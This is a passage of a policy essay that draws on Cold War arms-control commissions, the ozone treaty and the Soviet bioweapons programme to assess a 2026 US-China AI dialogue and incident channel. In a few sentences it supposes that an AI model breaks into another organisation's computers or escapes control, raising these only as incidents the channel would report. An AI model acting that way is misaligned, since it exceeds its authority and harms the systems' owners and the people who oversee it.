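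Lonergan thinks the Cold War record can help in judging the US-China measures, provided that people judge them as confidence-building. She sees a similar tension in both governments, which expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command but worry about what could happen if it influences a decision to use nuclear weapons. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warns of "strategic miscalculation" from military AI.

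She argues from this that confidence-building measures are a realistic way to reduce the risk of conflict. Columbia SIPA, her university's school of international affairs, highlighted her line that "neither would prefer to inadvertently or accidentally stumble into an AI-triggered war". She expects today's politics and the technology to create difficulties, and some opportunities, that the superpowers did not have.

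Her argument assumes only that both sides fear accidents, as the superpowers did when they set up the hotline in 1963. American and Chinese leaders need not want a slower race, and they could adopt everything she recommends while building as fast as they can. The superpowers were in that position for most of the 1970s, when they had a working hotline and an agreement on accidents but each added several thousand warheads.

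## How do standing commissions and reviews help a narrow agreement grow?

The European rules on military exercises grew stricter partly because the signatory governments kept meeting to discuss what had gone wrong. Some agreements make such meetings permanent by creating a *standing consultative body*, a commission in which the parties settle doubts about the agreement and adjust how it works. The US-China AI dialogue could become one, and supporters of the stepping-stone view might hope that it would then tighten its own rules over time. All four agreements compared here have had regular commissions or reviews, but only one clearly tightened its rules this way.

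### Inside the Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to oversee the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the freeze on missile launchers and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Its regulations, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), are nine short paragraphs long. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

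An American complaint began when intelligence analysts noticed something odd. An interagency group studied it, and the president decided whether to raise it. If he chose to, the American commissioner put the question to his Soviet counterpart, giving advance notice when possible. The regulations forbade publishing the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told senators that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous case before outsiders concluded that someone had cheated and the agreements were collapsing.

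The accused government then supplied information, though only as much as it chose. In 1973 the Americans saw new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. Soviet officials replied that they were underground launch-control posts, and Soviet crews eventually laid out pieces of the structures where American satellites could see them. The United States closed the matter in early 1977.

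Some disputes were about the meaning of a phrase. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974, a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet officials denied any improper test, but the activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised it. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of the phrase.

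The commission also worked out technical details without reopening the treaties. The 1972 agreements required each country to dismantle surplus weapons but did not explain how, so the commission wrote the procedures, which took effect in July 1974. In 1975 and 1976 it negotiated a protocol to speed up the urgent warnings that the 1971 accident agreement required. That protocol is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel.

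Finally, the commission had to hold two sessions a year, so neither government had to ask for a meeting, which might have looked like weakness or an accusation. By September 1979 the commission had held 15 sessions and was holding its sixteenth.

### What the commission could settle

The United States had raised eight questions by then. In most cases the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or explained it well enough to satisfy the Americans. The most impressive case came in 1976, when Soviet crews fell behind in dismantling old missile launchers that were being replaced by new ones on submarines. Before the Americans could complain, Soviet officials admitted that 41 were late. They promised to finish by 1 June and to begin no more sea trials of submarines with replacement launchers until then, and they kept both promises.

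Soviet complaints changed American conduct too. From 1973 the US Air Force covered missile silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while crews worked on the silos in bad weather. The Soviets said the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

The commission was much less useful when a government wanted a limit that it had failed to get in the original negotiations. In 1972 the Soviets refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced their own definition. The Soviets later deployed the SS-19, which was too big by the American definition but did not break the agreement. The commission discussed the missile briefly and left it to the negotiators of SALT II, who agreed on a definition. The ABM Treaty also authorised the commission to consider further limits on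 strategic arms, but the governments negotiated new limits in separate talks.

Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, said that the commission spent a small fraction of its time on complaints and most of the rest on implementation. He added that the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers of complaints from each side. The number of complaints was therefore a poor guide to which side was behaving worse.

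Senators worried about the privacy that both commissioners praised. Edmund Muskie told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the public heard specific charges of cheating and only general assurances in reply. John Glenn expected an administration that had spent millions promoting a treaty to be reluctant to accuse the other side of breaking it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unanswered suspicion would "become a boil" and damage the agreement more. Glenn's worry is close to the cover view, since a private commission could help two governments hide a failing agreement from their own citizens. The record up to 1979 gives his worry little support, because the American government kept raising questions.

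### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help direct a nationwide missile defence. This one was about 740 km from the nearest border and faced inland. The Americans raised the issue in the commission that autumn. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

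The dispute lasted six years. The commission had done well when an activity was ambiguous or easy to stop, but the radar was clearly a radar of the disputed kind and hard to give up. It was about 30 storeys high, and it covered a gap in Soviet early warning that would otherwise have required one or two radars in the remote north-east. Giving it up also meant admitting that the Soviet explanation for it was false. The commission worked by consensus and had no judge, so the Soviet commissioner could repeat that explanation for as long as Moscow told him to.

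More information would not have helped, because Soviet officials already knew that the radar violated the treaty. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has put online, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. He added that the Americans had heard many explanations about space and disputed them.

Pressure from outside the commission probably did more. When the five-yearly review of the treaty broke up over the radar in 1988, the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets levelled it (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). By then Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted such agreements. He had let American congressmen inspect the site in 1987 and then halted construction. In September 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions.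 The next month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" and that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Demolition had only just begun in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

A smaller dispute from the same years went better. In 1987 the Americans complained about parts of two dismantled missile-defence radars at Gomel, in what is now Belarus. The Soviets let inspectors examine the parts, although the treaty did not require inspection, and then destroyed the parts. The commission's rules had not changed since 1973, so the difference came from how much the Soviet government had to give up and who led that government.

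### Admirals and lost luggage

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two navies' leaders signed in May 1972, dealt with collisions and dangerous maneuvers. For years, ships and aircraft had headed straight at each other to force the other side to turn away. The agreement banned simulated attacks and shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, set common signals, and required the navies themselves to hold a review every year.

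*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation not to boast and to show no interest in secrets. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely replied, for no clear reason, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The meeting produced a protocol extending the agreement, then less than a year old, to merchant ships.

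The reviews continued through a much worse year. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, Soviet officers made a special effort to repair the damage. An American delegate thought they valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set their service apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces. If the delegate was right, the Soviet navy was a small example of what Haas expected in Europe, an organisation defending cooperation because it benefited from it.

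The reviews probably helped reduce incidents, but nobody can say by how much. Winkler writes that the number fell substantially in the first decade, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes Navy Secretary John Lehman saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Both judgements come from people close to the US Navy, and neither gives yearly figures. A book review from the Naval Historical Foundation (2018) mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, or about seven a year, but this means little without a matching count for the years before. The Vietnam War had also brought the two fleets close together, and it ended soon after the agreement began, which may explain some of the decline.

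The annual consultations also did not settle the main disagreement. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, and the Americans preferred general rules of good conduct. Moscow gave way in 1972 on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that it was still unresolved 45 years later. By then Russian jets were again flying very low past American destroyers, and in November 2017 one came within 50 feet of a patrol plane. The navies kept meeting, with some gaps. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), they skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in May 2021.

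### How the ozone treaty tightened itself

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the successful example of a narrow agreement that grew. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Within five years, its members had replaced a plan to halve CFCs with a plan to phase them out.

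| Meeting | CFCs, compared with 1986 | Halons, compared with 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | frozen from 1989, cut 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | frozen from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | cut 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 and 100% from 2000 | cut 50% from 1995 and 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | cut 75% from 1994 and 100% from 1996 | cut 100% from 1994 |

These dates applied to industrial countries, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had longer.

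Ordinary treaty amendments bind only the governments that ratify them, and ratification can take years. The protocol has a quicker procedure, called an *adjustment*, for chemicals it already covers. Any member can propose a deeper cut, and the treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the annual meeting. Members try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote that meets some further conditions. The cut binds every member, including any that voted against it, about six months after official notice. Members have always reached consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

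Members also had good information. They must report each year how much of the controlled chemicals they make, import and export, and expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. It also helped that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs and had substitutes to sell, and that a fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' extra costs.

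This is encouraging for the stepping-stone view, particularly because the protocol grew out of a 1985 convention that required little more than research and data exchange. But the convention came just as scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and that discovery may explain the speed better than any procedure. Countries also didn't expect to dominate their rivals by making more refrigerant. Finally, the adjustments started from an existing limit, which the SI Dialogue does not have.

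### Fifty years of reviewing the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but its members have held review conferences roughly every five years since 1980. In 1986 they agreed to send each other yearly reports on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they expanded what the reports cover. In most years, fewer than half the members have submitted these reports, which are known as confidence-building measures. The Soviet Union was secretly running a large biological weapons programme during the early conferences.

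The members did try to go further. A group of government scientists studied possible ways of checking compliance, and in 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The draft was nearly complete when the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said that it would not catch a determined cheat and could expose secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, stress the concern about companies' proprietary information. At the 2001 review conference the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended the conference for a year to avoid a complete collapse.

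Decisions required consensus, so one powerful opponent could block them. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes talks on verification as largely stagnant ever since. He adds that verification is technically difficult because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Some experts now doubt that anyone can truly verify the ban. A newer working group is seeking ways to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify it, but Fluegel found little sign of further action by that December.

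### Why one agreement grew and another stalled

| | Standing Consultative Commission | Incidents at Sea | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision rule | both agree | both agree | two-thirds can deepen cuts | consensus |
| Expert staff | officials with military and technical advisers | naval officers | secretariat and expert panels | no permanent unit until 2006, then three people |
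| Confidentiality | private | private | mostly public | mostly public |
| Data | satellites and notifications | each navy's own records | compulsory yearly figures | voluntary reports |
| Scheduled meetings | twice a year | yearly | yearly | main review about every five years |
| Did the parties want more? | clearer rules, but new limits only in other talks | yes on merchant ships, no on distances | yes | most did, the United States did not |
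| What grew | procedures and definitions | coverage | the limits themselves | voluntary reporting |

Four cases are too few to measure the effect of each feature, but some explanations look weaker than others. A schedule alone is clearly not enough, because the Biological Weapons Convention has had one for over 40 years and has grown little. Confidentiality helped settle complaints under the two superpower agreements, but the agreement that grew most worked largely in the open. Confidentiality matters more when a complaint would reveal how one country spies on another, as complaints about AI laboratories might well do.

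The row on what the parties wanted matches the results best. Each agreement grew where its members, or at least the powerful ones, already wanted it to, and stopped where there was real disagreement. The decision rule comes second, because it determines how many unwilling governments it takes to block a change. Montreal's two-thirds rule wouldn't help a body with two members, because both would still have to agree.

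Good data and expert staff let the parties make agreed changes faster and trust them more easily, much as the seismologists' preparation did for the nuclear test ban. They also helped the parties settle honest misunderstandings that would otherwise have looked like cheating.

### What the SI Dialogue has and lacks

The US-China arrangement has a promised November exchange, a planned channel and a senior sponsor in Bessent, but few of the features in the table. The governments have published no regular timetable, list of members or rules on confidentiality, and nobody has authority to settle what the arrangement's terms mean.

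The Geneva channel of 2024 did not survive the change of American administration, and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to its staffing. A White House director and an acting State Department envoy had led the American side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the delegations were mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. By contrast, the missile commission passed from Graybeal to Buchheim during the change from President Ford to President Carter and continued its work.

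*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" before an emergency, and regular sessions are the obvious way to build one. But the usual intervals are too long for AI. The question about Soviet silos took about four years to close. In the 1990s the missile commission spent nearly four years separating permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted defences (Cerniello, *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords*), and the United States left the treaty in 2002 before those agreements had taken effect. A five-year review of the September 2026 texts would not happen until 2031.

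Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues that measures tied to current AI capabilities will be out of date within months and that the terms must be "future proof". One way is to define an incident by what happened, such as a model entering another organisation's computers without permission, whatever the model's size. Broad definitions also lead to disputes, though. The ABM Treaty defined a missile defence by its purpose to cover future inventions, yet in 1985 the Reagan administration still claimed the right to test space-based lasers. The United States and China would therefore need both careful wording at the start and a way to update definitions quickly.

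A minimal charter could borrow much of its language from the 1973 regulations and still fit on one page:

- Each government names a commissioner and a deputy from its permanent staff, with technical advisers of its choice.
- They meet every three months, and within a week if either asks.
- Either may raise an incident in private, and the other answers in writing by a fixed deadline.
- A technical annex defines incidents and lists the facts that a warning must contain. The commissioners can change it by signing a new version, and they must review it at every meeting.
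- Proceedings stay private, but the governments publish the dates of meetings and the number of warnings each year.
- No session closes until the commissioners have set the date of the next.
- The commissioners may consider proposals for further measures, including limits.

The yearly count responds to Muskie's complaint. It would reveal no secrets, but outsiders could at least see whether anyone was using the channel. The last clause gives the commissioners a power that the missile commission had from the start. Washington and Moscow negotiated their new limits outside that commission, so the clause would do little unless Trump and Xi, or their successors, told the commissioners to use it.

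## Can safety talks survive the wider rivalry?

A commission can meet only while both governments send delegates, and governments often withdraw them over unrelated disputes. Diplomats have two doctrines for this. *Linkage* makes progress on one issue depend on a rival's conduct on another. *Insulation* keeps safety talks going whatever happens elsewhere.

### Linkage under Nixon and Kissinger

President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made linkage American policy in 1969. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy* contains a letter in which Nixon told senior officials that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". He acknowledged that the previous administration had tried to protect agreements with the Soviet Union from conflicts elsewhere. He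 thought that approach might be sound for scientific exchanges, but not for the most important issues.

President Nixon hoped to use arms talks, which he believed Moscow wanted, to get Soviet help over Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin, an approach known as linkage. After Nixon met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February 1969, the American diplomat Malcolm Toon thought the Soviets were interested in talks but "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Toon thought they might suspect Nixon of making arms control wait for a settlement on Germany, as President Eisenhower had.

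Moscow did little to end the Vietnam War, but the arms talks opened that November anyway. Linkage worked better over Berlin. Kissinger discussed Berlin and the arms talks with Dobrynin in a private channel and tied progress on one to progress on the other. In 1971 the four occupying powers signed an agreement that secured civilian access to West Berlin.

The best argument for linkage is that issues affect each other whether or not diplomats connect them. A president who signs agreements with a rival will lose domestic support for them if the rival then invades a neighbour, as Carter found with SALT II. Linkage can also make a deal possible when talks on one subject would fail. If one government cares most about safety and the other about trade, each can give up something it values less.

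But a government that starts linking issues may not be able to control which ones get linked. Kissinger had promised Moscow normal trade terms, and in 1974 Congress made those terms conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. The Soviet government rejected the arrangement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before the law passed.

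### The case for insulation

Governments are most likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack when they are already in a crisis. If they close their warning channel because of the crisis, they lose it when they need it most. A government that closes the channel to punish its rival also stops receiving warnings itself.

Linkage also lets any one of several disputes stop the talks. Suppose the United States and China have five serious disputes, and each has an 80% chance of not flaring up in a given year. If the disputes are independent and a flare-up in any of them would suspend the AI talks, the talks have only a 33% chance of lasting the year.

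In 1972, Soviet leaders largely kept arms control separate from the wider rivalry, an approach Nixon opposed. Weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon resumed bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and mined its harbours. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that these actions threatened everything the private channel was meant to build. The Soviets received Nixon anyway and signed SALT I, apparently because they wanted the agreement more than they wanted to punish him.

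Insulation has a serious practical weakness. It works only if both governments want it, whereas either can impose linkage alone.

### An oasis in a desert

In September 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that the United States hoped climate cooperation could be an oasis in the relationship. But if a desert surrounded the oasis, Wang said, it would sooner or later turn to desert too.

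Beijing acted on this eleven months later, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It cancelled calls between regional military commanders, a round of defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, crime and migration. Xi and Biden agreed to resume climate talks that November, but did not agree to restore the military channels until November 2023.

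The cancelled maritime meetings are the closest US-China equivalent of the Incidents at Sea reviews, which the American and Soviet navies kept holding through the crisis of 1983. American and Soviet ships encountered each other all over the world, so both navies gained from safer encounters. American and Chinese forces mostly encounter each other near China, and Chinese officers have long objected that safety rules make it easier for Americans to operate there. Beijing may therefore have thought it would lose less than Washington if the meetings were cancelled.

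The United States has used linkage too. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese surveillance balloon was crossing American territory.

In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials had held only one round, the previous November. Four months later Xi and Biden still made their statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so a joint statement was evidently easier to agree on than regular talks were to sustain.

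The AI talks, by contrast, lapsed after Geneva without either government announcing a suspension. Insulating them from other disputes would not have prevented this, since no such dispute had clearly caused it.

Unofficial contacts lasted longer. Thorbecke counts a dozen discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years in a *Track II dialogue*, in which experts or former officials talk without speaking for their governments. Such a dialogue is easier to protect than official talks, partly because cancelling it sends a weaker message. The participants also can't commit their governments to anything.

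### New chip rules before Shenzhen

Chip controls were among Beijing's main concerns when Xi went to Washington in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that even the chips the US government had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there. The two governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel without settling the dispute over chip controls.

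On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its AI chip controls. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes two main changes. Data centres outside the United States now need American approval before they give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese companies may still rent capacity inside the United States, and they may use foreign data centres for systems that recommend content.

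EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for some of this access at 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A leading developer would need many times more to train its best model.

The new rules threatened China's access to advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. China's Foreign Ministry said the rules ran "counter to the consensus" between the two countries, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

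The AI announcements still went ahead. Xi repeated his statement about human control, and Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", which he did not describe. When Bessent announced the understanding on military AI on 20 November, he also defended the chip restrictions and said the remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne.

Four days later China extended a concession of its own. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for earlier chip controls, and suspended the ban in November 2025. China could have let the suspension expire on 27 November, which would have restored the ban, but it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

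Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai called this compartmentalising. He said in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

### Resilience, or nothing to lose?

On the hopeful reading, the two governments have learned to separate AI safety from their disputes. Washington acted against an important Chinese interest just before a summit, and Beijing did not refuse to discuss AI in response.

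But the Shenzhen statements required neither government to give anything up, so they could survive almost any quarrel. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls Bessent's military understanding "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". She also writes that AI safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the summit. The statements survived the chip dispute, but the talks, which remain unconfirmed, may not have.

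That safety talks demand little of either side can't fully explain why they survive, though. The maritime safety meetings demanded very little of China, and it cancelled them in 2022 anyway. A government also loses little by cutting such a channel, which makes doing so a convenient way to protest. Beijing could have done this in November 2026 but apparently did not.

One possible reason is that the quarrel was about chips. China suspended talks in 2022 and 2024 in response to American actions over Taiwan, but chip controls have not had the same effect. The United States imposed sweeping controls in October 2022, and about five weeks later Xi agreed to restart climate talks. It tightened them in October 2023, a month before the two presidents agreed to hold the first AI talks. When Washington widened the controls again in December 2024, China retaliated by restricting mineral exports. These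 cases suggest that Beijing tends to respond to economic pressure in kind and to reserve diplomatic suspensions for disputes over Taiwan, though there are too few cases to establish a rule.

Xi also had reasons to protect the whole relationship that autumn, not just the AI talks. The Straits Times reports that he wanted stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and that Beijing was relying on his rapport with Trump to get through the dispute. There was a general breakdown in relations in August 2022 but not in November 2026, so the later dispute provides little evidence about whether the AI talks could survive one.

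There is some evidence that safety talks can survive the wider rivalry, but it is weak. A dispute over chips does not automatically end discussion of AI safety, even though both concern the same technology. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test. If officials kept answering incident warnings while their governments cancelled all other contacts, that would be stronger evidence that the talks can last.

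### Trading safety for chips

Linkage can be an offer as well as a punishment. For example, China could promise more on AI safety if the United States loosened its chip controls. Sheehan and Thorbecke both oppose this trade, and Thorbecke writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips."

Sheehan distrusts half-hearted concessions because AI safety is a complex problem that keeps changing. A government that tests its models only as a favour to a rival has no reason to look hard for new faults. Rewarding precautions could even make a country less safe at first, because Chinese officials who expected a reward from Washington would have a reason to delay precautions they already planned. The bargain is also uneven, since a government can abandon its promise the day after the chips are delivered, while a developer can use those chips for years.

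These are strong objections to rewarding a country for precautions it needs for its own security, but they are weaker when the reward is for restraint, because a real limit on development makes a state give up something it wants. China has less advanced computing power than the United States, so a freeze at current levels could leave it permanently behind, an outcome Salib expects it to reject. If he is right, the United States would have to offer something in return, and access to chips is an obvious candidate.

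The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a bargain of this kind. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and regular inspections, and other governments lifted economic sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the limits. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. Iran's leaders could comply without sharing the American view of the danger, but they had much less reason to do so once the sanctions returned.

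A trade of chips for AI limits would have the same weakness. It would also need a definite limit and a way to check it, which the Iran deal had and the September texts lack. Otherwise, the United States would be giving up chips for the kind of promise that Sheehan and Thorbecke distrust. If the deal had both, the United States could release chips in stages as inspectors confirmed each step. The extra chips might still speed up Chinese AI development, so the limit would have to restrain that development more than the chips accelerated it.

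The United States may have less to offer over time. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own. He had an interest in playing down the value of American chips to China, and Beijing's protests over rented computing power suggest it still wants them. But if China does catch up in chipmaking, American export controls will be worth less in a bargain.

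Keeping safety talks separate from other disputes therefore suits incident warnings better than limits. Both countries benefit from hearing that a dangerous model has escaped, so neither should need concessions in return for sharing or receiving warnings. A limit that burdens one country more than the other will probably have to be part of a wider bargain, and disputes over other parts of that bargain could end the limit.

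## What does the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention show?

An agreement can also fail without anyone leaving it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and stayed in it for the next two decades, while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme any country has built. In a *Book Review* of the main scholarly history, Carus (2014) calls this possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. It is one of the best examples for supporters of the cover view, but the evidence supports only some of the lessons they might draw from it.

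### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons and kept only defensive research, according to the National Security Archive. He did not wait for Moscow to do the same. By the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

Britain had already given up its own biological weapons and wanted a treaty against them. Milton Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site verification. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text, removing both provisions.

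Governments signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the Soviet government ratified the convention, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

### The civilian front

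The Soviet programme dated from 1928. According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), Soviet commanders had plenty of nuclear weapons by the late 1960s and thought biological ones less important. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well connected in the Kremlin, changed their minds with a paper on the military uses of new biotechnology. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. In 1973 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to carry out much of the work.

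Smithson puts the workforce at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for a directorate of the Defence Ministry and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture. Many Biopreparat sites also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export.

Very few of these people knew the full purpose of their work. Leitenberg's slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe an institute with 4,200 staff, of whom 30 had clearance to know that its work was offensive. The official story for everyone else was civilian research or, for those with more access, defence against foreign weapons. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles containing the ban.

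### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city for 13 years.

Rumours of an accident reached a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany that October. American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* includes an assessment, from a White House file of March 1980, that found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapon stocks but saw too little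 evidence of current production.

The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. The Soviet government was itself breaking the convention, so this was a very direct use of an agreement as cover.

Some independent scientists doubted the American account too. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence for the CIA and was not convinced. In 1988 he called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible". After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994),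 concludes that anthrax that escaped from the site caused the epidemic.

### Two defectors and a confession

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described what the organisation really did. Soviet officials expected awkward questions, and internal papers published by the journalist David Hoffman in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show them arguing over how to reply. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Moscow was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and perhaps exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

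The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the Foreign Ministry a written denial to send in reply. By Alibek's account, the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In August the foreign minister, Shevardnadze, nevertheless told the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." His talking points, which the Meselson Archive holds, begin with an acknowledgement that Soviet credibility was at stake.

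American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and Eduard Shevardnadze about the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it. Western experts first visited Soviet biological facilities in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

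Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct. On 11 April he issued a decree committing Russia to the convention, and in May he repeated the admission in public. He had promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, but he never did. On 24 August the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they were still worried, according to The Spectator (1993). Alibek defected that autumn.

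### The inspections that stopped

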